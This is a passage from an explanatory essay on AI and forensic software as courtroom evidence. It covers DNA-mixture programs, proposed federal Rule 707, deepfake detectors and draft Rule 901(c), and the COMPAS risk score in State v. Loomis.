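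Two programs can also share an error when the same person operates both. *A mixed DNA profile controversy revisited* describes an analysis in which someone entered the competing hypotheses into LRmix Studio incorrectly, making the likelihood ratios 60 to 70 orders of magnitude too large. An analyst who misunderstands the hypotheses could make the same mistake in a second program. In *Anderson*, one company ran all six. The comparison would have been more independent if the defense or another laboratory had repeated the runs, although everyone would still have relied on the state laboratory's original data.

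For the same reason, a court can't multiply the ratios from two programs that analyzed the same DNA as if the ratios were separate pieces of evidence.

### Which program to believe

Disagreement can change a court's confidence more than agreement does. If two programs give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If both normally err 1% of the time, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so the chance that a given program is wrong rises from 1% to 50%. A third program may not resolve the disagreement, because it may share an error with one of the others.

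Kalafut and colleagues borrow a comparison with weather forecasting from Charles Berger. When two forecasters disagree, knowing that one has been right 90% of the time and the other 50% helps predict the weather, while knowing only that they disagree doesn't. Error rates help in the same way when two programs disagree. If one program errs in 1% of cases and the other in 5%, and the errors are independent, the better program will be right in about 84% of their disagreements.

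Likelihood ratios are harder to judge than yes-or-no answers, because two sound programs can give different ratios if one uses more of the data. A ratio of 24 might be a fair summary of 24 peaks. But a court given ratios of 24 and 1.2 million for the same evidence can tell only that at least one figure is misleading or far less certain than it looks, not which one.

*A tale of two PG systems* (2024) reports 152 comparisons made by running STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 DNA mixtures from known donors. The programs reached the same conclusion in about 91% of the comparisons and opposite conclusions in two. In the other 12, one program's result was inconclusive and the other's was not. Their likelihood ratios agreed less closely for people who had contributed under 100 picograms of DNA, so the overall rate of agreement is a poor guide to how well the programs would agree on a faint sample like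 the one on the bag.

Thompson and Kalafut's team agree that only tests on known samples can show which settings are accurate. For the drug case, the laboratory could have prepared mixtures with the same amount of DNA, the same proportions and similar degradation, then had analysts who didn't know who the donors were run both programs at settings fixed in advance. In *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023), Thompson quotes PCAST's similar advice that judges check whether published validation studies cover samples like the one in the case.

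Such a study could check the size of the ratios as well as the conclusions. A sound program should give no more than one true contributor in 24 a ratio of 24 or more in favor of non-contribution. The same limit applies to high ratios among non-contributors, with the hypotheses reversed. A few hundred mixtures would show whether STRmix stays near or below that rate, about 4%. Confirming TrueAllele's figure of 1.2 million would take about 3.6 million error-free trials, but disproving it could take far fewer. If TrueAllele excluded one or two of several hundred true contributors that strongly, it would almost certainly be overstating its results for samples of this kind.

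## Proposed federal Rule 707 on AI output offered without an expert

In the disputes over STRmix and TrueAllele, an expert who understood the program defended it in court, and the other side could question the expert. Federal law does not clearly require such testimony. In 2025, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence proposed Rule 707 to cover AI output offered without an expert. It rewrote the proposal in May 2026 and has not adopted it.

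### How AI output can bypass Rule 702

Furman, the committee's chair, describes two ways a party can avoid Rule 702. The party can call a lay witness who merely "pressed the button", such as a police officer who ran a photograph through a face-recognition program and does not know how it works. Or it can offer the output without a witness, because Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a written certificate from a qualified person. Either way, the judge may never have to decide whether the program is reliable.

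Other rules help only a little. Rule 701 stops lay witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge, but an officer who repeats a program's conclusion can say that the opinion isn't his. The hearsay rule limits testimony about what another person said outside court, so it doesn't cover a program's output. *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints an extreme example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Most judges would probably exclude that testimony as unfairly prejudicial, but they would be using their general discretion, not applying a reliability test.

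### Puloka and Weber

Two state trial judges rejected AI output in widely cited rulings from 2024. In *State v. Puloka*, prosecutors in Washington State charged Joshua Puloka with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle, and he claimed self-defense. A bystander had filmed the shooting on a phone, and the defense hired a videographer to sharpen the blurry recording with a commercial AI program. Programs of this kind learn from many examples what sharp video usually looks like, then predict the missing detail. The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, and the added detail came from the program's predictions.

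Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version in March 2024. Washington follows Frye, and he found that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. The videographer had long experience in film and video production but no forensic training. McCullough reasonably looked to forensic analysts rather than film editors, who want a recording to look good, because Puloka's jurors needed to know what people were doing in the seconds before the shots.

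In *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York, a damages expert used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculations. He could not remember what he had typed into it, name its sources or explain how it worked. The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021, and repeated the question on other computers. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He also asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the answer was that experts should verify them.

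The three figures differ by only about 0.3%, which might not matter in many damages disputes. But the question has one correct answer, so at least two were wrong. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random and may search the web, so the same question can produce different answers.

Repeating a question in this way can reveal a minimum error rate. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer to a certain kind of question with probability e. Two runs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 2e. If the runs disagree with probability d, then

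e ≥ d/2

A system that contradicts itself on 20% of repeated questions must be wrong at least 10% of the time, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. Consistent answers don't set a maximum error rate, because a system can repeat the same mistake every time. A developer could make Copilot give identical answers by removing the randomness, but those answers could all be wrong.

Schopf did not accept the expert's damages figures. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that a judge should hold a Frye hearing before admitting it. *Weber* is a ruling by one county judge and does not bind other New York courts.

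Rule 707 would not have applied to either case, because the party offering AI output in each also offered a witness as an expert. The expert in *Weber* damaged his own evidence by admitting what he didn't know about Copilot. If the trust's beneficiary could have submitted a printout with a certificate instead, no witness would have made those admissions.

### From the 2025 text to the 2026 redraft

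Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 on May 2, 2025, to seek public comment on the first version, with the Justice Department dissenting. Its parent committee approved publication on June 10. According to the law firm, the committee's example was a medical malpractice case in which a party offers an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Rule 702 would apply if a doctor gave that opinion in court, and Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the report.

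The committee had received no comments by its meeting on November 5, 2025, but it held two public hearings in January and eventually received more than 70, according to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Of the 59 comments Furman counted by the February deadline, three supported the rule without qualification, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it.

The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, then drafted three alternatives. The first required an expert to prove to the judge that the AI output was reliable. The third also required an expert at trial, whom the opponent could cross-examine, and would have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702. Committee members preferred the second, which ordinarily required an expert at the admissibility stage but let a judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances".

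| | Published in 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Machine-generated evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Reliability test | Refers the judge to Rule 702(a)–(d) | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert to prove reliability | Not required | Ordinarily required |
| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the committee's note | Required by the rule |
| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts open to judicial notice |

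Both versions apply only when no expert witness presents the output and Rule 702 would apply if a witness testified to the same thing. The redraft favors using an expert, but Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee, pointed out that a party might "provide" one by submitting a sworn statement before trial. The jury could then receive the AI output without hearing from an expert.

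The exemption for judicial notice would cover technologies such as Google Maps, when used for driving distances. The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, objected that judges would disagree about which technologies qualified. Roth expected some disagreement at first, then consensus. But judges may also accept a technology without testing its accuracy, as New Jersey judges did with fingerprint evidence for a century.

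The redraft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which defines it as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. Many commenters had thought the earlier term, "machine-generated," was too broad because it might include emails and faxes. But the new wording leaves it unclear whether FST would count as AI, since its 0.97 rule was ordinary handwritten code. A defendant would have just as much reason to challenge that rule as one that a program had learned from data.

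Roth had suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That wording seems better because the rule is meant for programs that do an expert's job, whatever technique they use. It would also exclude emails without requiring judges to decide what AI is.

### What the committee's note tells judges to consider

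A draft note to the redraft lists considerations for judges deciding whether AI output is reliable:

- whether the system's inputs are adequate, including whether its training data represents the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
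- whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through research licenses
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the system works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose

The court decided *Russell* on the second consideration, where the laboratory seemed not to have validated STRmix for enough contributors. The expert in *Weber* would have had difficulty with the third because he hadn't kept his prompt. In each case, the proponent is best placed to supply the missing information.

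The fourth goes further than Bove in *Anderson* or Sutton in *Gissantaner*, neither of whom required independent testing under Rule 702. A defendant could cite the Rule 707 note in asking for independent evaluation of TrueAllele if its output were offered without an expert, but not if Perlin testified, even though his testimony would not make the program any more independently tested.

This result is odd, since the committee wanted to avoid two standards for the same technology. At a January hearing, a witness argued that the committee should define standards for machine opinions instead of borrowing "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Hearing*, 2026). Capra objected that AI output would then face one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. He was right about the rule's text, but a better way to keep the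 standards aligned would be to apply the note's list to experts who rely on AI as well. Judges could do that now, because nothing in Rule 702 prevents it.

### Systems that nobody can explain

The note also addresses AI systems whose results nobody can explain, and it attributes this to the machine having "developed the ability to program itself". That description is misleading for most of these systems. Developers choose a mathematical structure and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs fit the training examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and reading the settings seldom reveals why the system gave a particular answer. The note says this happens "sometimes", but it is normal for large AI systems.

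Under the note, a judge should usually find that the proponent of an unexplainable system has not shown it to be reliable. The proponent can qualify for an exception by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by offering proof of a low error rate, such as validation studies. Since so many AI systems are unexplainable, judges would probably decide most disputes under this exception.

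The exception is sensible, and PCAST treated fingerprint examiners in much the same way. But the note sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, so a proponent could rely on a study too small to rule out a substantial error rate.

Developers of commercial AI systems often replace the underlying model while keeping the product's name, so validation studies may cover only older versions, as Upturn complained about TrueAllele in *Pickett*. A chatbot's developer may release a new version between the analysis and the hearing, and the old one may no longer be available to test. A validation study should therefore identify the exact version and settings, and a party that plans to rely on the output should make sure the opponent can still run that version with those settings.

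### Arguments over whether the rule is needed

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which support a rule, told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule to stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

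Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee in May that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a company whose tools copy data from phones. She said a simple copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but an AI tool that searches those contents for patterns or infers who is connected to whom is doing an analyst's work. Roth agreed and added that, without a new rule, a judge could admit such an analysis through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

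The Justice Department would prefer to have no Rule 707. Shapiro said that AI output offered without an expert was an anticipated problem that had not yet arisen in court. She thought judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She also worried about the rule's effect on common technologies that combine AI with other software.

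It is hard to tell from published rulings how common the problem is, because judges rarely write opinions about evidence that nobody challenged, and most criminal defendants plead guilty before a judge rules on anything. Both sides also have an interest, since prosecutors would often offer this evidence and defenders would often face it. Still, Owens's account deserves some weight because she described evidence that defenders had encountered, while Shapiro relied mostly on an absence of cases. Rule 611 is also a weak substitute because it allows but does not require a judge to demand an expert.

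The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise and limited government, objected for a different reason. Its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supported the rule's goal but said the published text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The text set out how to admit AI output without an expert. Roth replied in her comment letter that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about the law, but lawyers may be more willing to use a route that a rule describes. The redraft partly addresses the concern by making an expert the ordinary requirement, and its note says the reliability standards will ordinarily be impossible to meet without one.

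### The October 2026 meeting

In May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to continue discussing the redraft at its fall meeting, with advice from AI specialists and practicing lawyers. It planned to consider Rule 707 alongside Rule 901(c), a separate draft on fabricated evidence. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, described the purpose of the discussion more skeptically, as evaluating whether the two rules were necessary.

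The committee met in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the meeting's opening panel on deepfakes. The meeting appears to have produced no published decision on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, partly because of concerns about burdens on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin goes further and writes that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period". That is true of the 2025 text, but the committee was still working on the redraft after the period ended.

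If the committee revives the rule, it would have to publish it for comment again, because the redraft differs enough from the 2025 version. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Delay would give the committee more cases to learn from but leave the existing gap open while AI tools become more common in investigations.

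### Smith v. Arizona and the missing witness

Cross-examination is the usual protection against a mistaken or dishonest witness, and the hearsay rule exists largely to preserve it. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the opponent can't question the person who made it. In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment also gives defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them.

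The Supreme Court applied that right to forensic work in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). The state laboratory analyst who tested the suspected drugs had left the laboratory before Jason Smith's trial. Prosecutors called a different analyst, who relied on her notes and report to give what he called his own opinion that the substances were illegal drugs. The Court held that her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution had in effect used them to prove what they asserted. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the statements were "testimonial", which they had to be for the Sixth Amendment to apply.

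Lower courts disagree about how far the ruling extends. Furman reports that most seem to read it as barring an expert from relying on an absent analyst's testimonial report even if the jury never hears what the report says. Rule 703 allows experts to rely on inadmissible material of this kind, so the committee considered amending it but decided to wait.

Courts have generally held that output a machine produces by itself is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that the hearsay rule did not apply to coordinates Google Earth had automatically marked on a satellite image, because the program had made the relevant assertion. Possible malfunctions were to be addressed through authentication. If the Arizona laboratory had used an AI system to examine the chemical data and write the same conclusions, Smith could still have confronted someone about how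 the laboratory handled the samples, but perhaps nobody about the analysis itself. A laboratory could thus weaken a defendant's rights, even unintentionally, by replacing an analyst with a program.

The Rule 707 note acknowledges that attacking AI output at trial may be harder than attacking an expert's testimony. It suggests opponents could present reports, data and their own experts, or show that the system had given inconsistent answers. It also recommends that judges consider instructing jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) says the committee had tentatively approved similar language the previous November.

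Opponents can also test an AI system in ways they could not test a human witness, who would remember the earlier questions. A defense expert could give a face-recognition program the same photograph a thousand times, change the lighting or substitute a picture of someone else, and record how the result changes. This could be more informative than cross-examination, but only if the opponent can run the same version of the program and can afford an expert to do it. Without access to the program, the opponent can't test it, and if its output is offered without an expert, there is also no witness to question.

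### Bellin's proposal to treat AI statements as hearsay

Bellin would close the gap by redefining hearsay to include statements by AI. A witness generally can't repeat what another person told him, and under this proposal he generally couldn't repeat what ChatGPT told him either. Bellin argues that the existing hearsay framework is well suited to sorting AI evidence because it would admit some AI statements and exclude others.

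Treating AI output as hearsay has practical advantages over Rule 707. The output would be excluded by default, and trial lawyers already know when to make a hearsay objection. A judge would not first have to decide whether a chatbot's answer was equivalent to expert testimony, so in the example of the officer and ChatGPT, the defense lawyer could simply object.

Treating AI output as hearsay has a weakness, which is that many hearsay exceptions depend on facts about people. Courts admit a startled person's exclamation partly because the person has had little time to invent a lie, and they admit statements to a doctor because patients want proper treatment. Neither reason applies to a chatbot. The exception for routine business records fits better, but it could let in reports from an unvalidated AI system because a company produced them every day. The residual exception requires "sufficient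 guarantees of trustworthiness", so a judge applying it to a face-recognition result would have to ask about error rates and validation, much as under Rule 707.

The two proposals therefore differ less than they appear to for output that matters to a case. Bellin's would do more to keep casual chatbot answers out of court, and Rule 707 would give judges more guidance on evaluating a serious forensic tool. Neither could extend the Sixth Amendment to machines, because the rules of evidence can't change the Constitution.

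### State rules

States often model their evidence rules on the federal ones, so the federal delay affects them too. Bellin writes that states have been unable to reach consensus on a solution. Louisiana amended its civil procedure code in 2025 to require lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. This requirement addresses fabricated evidence, but a genuine printout from an unreliable program would satisfy it.

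In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported on November 3 that the committee expected to have the rule text that month.

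## Deepfake detectors and the draft rule on fabricated evidence

Rule 707 would apply to evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that someone has made or altered with AI and passes off as genuine. A party who claims that an opponent's file is a deepfake may run it through a detector, usually another AI system, and offer the result as a reason to exclude the file. The committee that drafted Rule 707 has also drafted Rule 901(c) on how judges should handle these challenges, but it has not decided whether the rule is needed.

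### What detectors look for

Detectors look for traces that the generating software leaves. Some are visible, such as shadows that fall in inconsistent directions or lip movements that don't fit the words. Others are too faint to see. For example, a camera's sensor adds a characteristic pattern of noise to every picture it takes, and a generated picture lacks that pattern. Many generators also build an image by enlarging a smaller one, which can leave a regular grid in the pixels.

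To build most of these tests, developers train a neural network on files they know to be genuine or fake, adjusting its settings until the fakes tend to get higher scores. They then choose a threshold, and the detector flags any file that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files, so a claim that a detector catches 95% of fakes means little without its false-positive rate at the same threshold.

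A detector trained this way learns whatever happened to separate the two sets of files. If all the fakes came from three generators, it may learn the quirks of those three and miss a fake from a fourth. If the fakes were more heavily compressed than the genuine files, it may learn to flag compression, which is present in almost every video sent through a messaging app. People who make fakes can also test them against a detector and keep only those that pass. *Deepfakes in Court*, a law review article, calls the result a "cat-and-mouse game".

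### Watermarks and signed records

Some tools sold as detectors read an invisible watermark that the generator added on purpose, rather than looking for these traces. In October 2026 Google opened a public website that checks files for its SynthID watermark, but the site recognizes only output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao tools, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026). A forger can use another company's generator, so the absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real.

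A watermark is better evidence that someone used AI, but it doesn't show what they used it for. In November 2026 Congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of himself watching football with his father. SynthID and OpenAI's checker both correctly detected AI, but readers wrongly concluded that the photograph was AI-generated, and a note on the post still labeled it that way two days later. *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026) explains that the photograph was real and that Khanna had used AI to blur some family pictures in it.

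Chatbots can make the same kind of mistake when interpreting images. Novak had Google's Gemini generate a picture of two politicians with a McDonald's mascot. When asked about the picture, Gemini answered that someone had added the mascot to a real photograph, but the whole scene was fake.

Unlike detectors, signed records document where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI, is developing such records, called "content credentials", according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made the file and signs that record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the file since.

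Checking a file's signed credentials doesn't depend on knowing what fakes look like, so new generators don't make the check less accurate. But it shows only that a particular device or program signed the file. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake. Most recordings have no credentials, and many websites strip them out, so missing credentials are no reason to suspect a file.

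Government Technology reported that Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, has suggested that AI companies keep a fingerprint of every image they generate, so that a court could ask a company whether an image is one of its own. This would help with images from companies that cooperate, but not with those from generators that people run on their own computers.

### Tests on material from outside the laboratory

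Detectors often do well on files that resemble their training data, but a video from a witness's phone may have little in common with that data. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in March 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, mostly on social media, and ran existing detectors on them.

Performance was measured as the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine file, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On this measure, open-source detectors did worse than on earlier benchmarks by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, enough to take a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Retraining on some of the new material helped, which suggests that unfamiliar fakes were a large part of the problem. Commercial detectors also did better than the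 open-source ones, but they did not match human forensic analysts.

This is good evidence that laboratory results don't carry over to real cases, but a judge can't use it to determine how often a particular detector is wrong today. The fakes date from 2024, and generators have improved since. The measure also averages over every threshold, while a court needs the false-positive and false-negative rates at the threshold that the opponent's expert used.

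Reuters ran a smaller test in July 2026 on Meta's new watermark-reading tool. The tool recognized all 40 images that the reporters had made with Meta's generator. After they cropped the images to a half or a third of their original size, it missed 45% of them (Yildirim, 2026, *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*). Meta had advertised that the watermark would survive cropping. Even for uncropped images, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%, because the sample was only 40 images. These trials used only AI images, so they couldn't reveal any false positives.

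### Draft Rule 901(c)

Capra (2024) warns that a deepfake could pass the ordinary test for authenticity, which is easy to meet, and then fool the jury. A court could admit a cloned voice solely on the testimony of a witness who honestly believes they recognize it.

The committee's working draft, which Furman sets out, would raise the standard in two steps. An opponent who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. Pointing out that deepfakes exist is not enough. If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic; otherwise, the ordinary test applies.

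According to the draft note, a witness who vouches for the recording will usually not be enough at the second step, because the witness may have been fooled too. This makes sense for someone who only recognizes a voice, but a judge could reasonably give much more weight to testimony from a person who filmed the event and still has the phone.

An opponent who planned to present evidence of fabrication would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court excused the lack of notice, for example because the problem came to light during the trial. The rule would cover items that normally need no witness to authenticate them, such as newspapers.

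Khanna's photograph shows a difficulty with "in part". AI produced some of its pixels, so a watermark reading might be enough to open an inquiry into a picture whose important contents are genuine. Khanna could probably end the inquiry by producing the original, but a proponent who had kept only the edited copy would have a harder time doing so.

### How many flagged videos would be fake

Suppose opponents challenge 10,000 videos, of which 2% are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. It will flag 190 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine videos. Of the 680 flagged videos, only 190, or about 28%, are fake.

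The flag is still informative because it raises the chance that a video is fake from 2% to 28%. How much it should change a judge's view depends on how common fakes are among videos like the one in dispute. The table also includes a hypothetical weaker detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of genuine videos, as might happen when fakes come from an unfamiliar generator.

| Share of challenged videos that are fake | Chance that a flagged video is fake (95% caught, 5% wrongly flagged) | Chance that a flagged video is fake (70% caught, 20% wrongly flagged) |
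|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 7% |
| 5% | 50% | 16% |
| 20% | 83% | 47% |
| 50% | 95% | 78% |

Nobody knows what share of challenged videos are fake in any court. It probably varies with the case, because a party with a specific reason to doubt a video is more likely to be right than one who challenges everything.

### Whether a flag should open the inquiry

The draft's first step uses the phrase "sufficient to support a finding". In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court interpreted similar wording to mean that a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not. On that reading, a flag that puts the chance of fabrication at 28% is not enough by itself.

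There is a case for letting a detector's flag open the inquiry anyway, because an inquiry doesn't exclude the video, and a proponent with a genuine recording can often produce the original file or the person who made it. If a flag weren't enough, 190 fakes in the example would face only the ordinary test unless the opponents found other evidence. But accepting it would make the proponents of 490 genuine videos meet the higher standard, and some would fail because they had lost the phone or couldn't afford an expert.

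An opponent could also run a video through many detectors and report only the ones that flag it as fake. If ten detectors each have a 5% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will flag a genuine video is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Detectors trained on similar files will share some errors, which lowers that figure. The draft's notice requirement doesn't mention detectors that found nothing, and it should require the opponent to disclose those results as well.

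A flag should therefore count toward the first step but usually not satisfy it alone. It is much stronger when combined with a fact about the case, such as the supposed speaker's sworn denial or a proponent's refusal to hand over the original. A flag alone could be enough if the detector had a low enough false-positive rate on similar material. If 2% of challenged videos are fake and the detector catches 95% of fakes, that rate would have to be below about 1.9%. By the 3/n rule, a study would need to test around 155 genuine videos with no false flags to support a rate that low.

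A judge deciding whether to admit an item is generally not bound by the rules of evidence, so an opponent could probably use a detector's result to open the inquiry without first satisfying Rule 702. Judges may therefore have to ask for evidence of the detector's reliability themselves. An opponent who wanted to show the same result to the jury through an expert would have to show that it is reliable.

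### What judges have relied on

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video, Exhibit 6C, that supposedly showed a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness had a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitches, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*. She concluded that AI had generated the video and dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she suspected the video was AI-generated but had not proved it, and she refused.

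Kolakowski seems to have relied mainly on watching the video rather than on a detector. The signs she described are good reasons for suspicion, and together they make an innocent explanation less likely. But a poor video connection can also blur a face and repeat movements, and nobody has measured how often judges confuse a bad connection with a fake. Her approach will also work less well as fakes improve, since it depends on the forger using a bad generator.

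Judges have been unwilling to accept claims of fabrication without evidence. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario judge accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) describes the case and the council's guidance, which warns judges against accepting such claims merely because the technology exists and against dismissing them without consideration.

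American judges ruled similarly before deepfakes were common. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court set aside a judgment for the defendant after defense counsel told jurors, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". These rulings limit the liar's dividend, the advantage a dishonest party gains when people know that any recording might be fake. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* notes that defense attorneys have begun to use this "deepfake defense".

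### Why the committee is waiting

The committee thinks an amendment is unwarranted for now because few courts have dealt with possible deepfakes. It asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, to survey judges. Only 15 of the 931 judges in the survey (1.6%) reported having faced a deepfake issue, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The survey also found that an objection without supporting evidence would fail in most federal courtrooms, as Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports, so many judges already apply something like the draft's first step.

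Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued since 2020 that courts have the tools they need, and repeated this in a talk summarized by Starling Lab (2026). Delfino (2025), a law professor who proposed her own version of Rule 901(c), answers that existing methods such as witness testimony and metadata checks may miss AI manipulation. Pfefferkorn's position fits the rulings on baseless objections well. Delfino is concerned about fakes so convincing that nobody objects to them, which can't be counted by surveying judges.

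One survey response described a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material and a grand jury indicted someone based on it. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa found no public sign that a forensic examination had caught the fake, or that AI had produced it. If the informant used actors or ordinary editing software, draft Rule 901(c) would not have applied, because it covers only generative AI. The committee has asked whether the rule should cover all AI, but even that would leave out forgeries made without AI, which can harm a defendant just as much.

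The committee wants to keep the draft ready in case deepfakes become common. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, it decided in 2025 not to publish the text for comment, partly because it wanted a provision it could put into effect quickly. But a new federal rule normally needs public comment, Supreme Court approval and a waiting period in Congress. Publishing the draft now would shorten that process without committing anyone to adopt it.

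## COMPAS and the use of a second model to explain the first

Researchers can test a deepfake detector without knowing how it works, because they can check its answers against files they made themselves. Such a test doesn't show why a program gave a particular answer, for example whether it counted a person's age or sex against them. When the developer keeps the program secret, outsiders sometimes build a second model that imitates its outputs and treat the second model's workings as an explanation of the original. Journalists and academics both did this with COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and reached opposite conclusions about race from the same Florida scores.

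### The risk score in State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included an assessment from COMPAS, which Northpointe designed to draw on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Three bars on a scale of one to ten showed that he had a high pretrial risk, a high risk of reoffending and a high risk of reoffending violently.

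The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. The two sentences added up to six years of confinement and five of supervision. The judge later said the sentences would have been the same without COMPAS.

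Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test, but the justices did not decide that question because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. His main argument was that using COMPAS violated his due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret calculation.

Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions about his record with the answers, including 12 arrests, and he could point out any mistakes. He could not see how Northpointe weighted the answers or turned them into scores, which the company treated as a trade secret. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared each man with other men. The justices ruled against him without deciding which was true.

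In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that it was enough for Loomis to be able to check his answers and argue that other information made the scores wrong. But checking the answers is of limited use without the formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form after he had been denied parole. Finding it did not help him because he couldn't show that it had affected his score. Cen and colleagues add that a defendant who sees only his own answers and score can't tell whether the result reflects something about him, an effect of his group, or a comparison with the wrong population.

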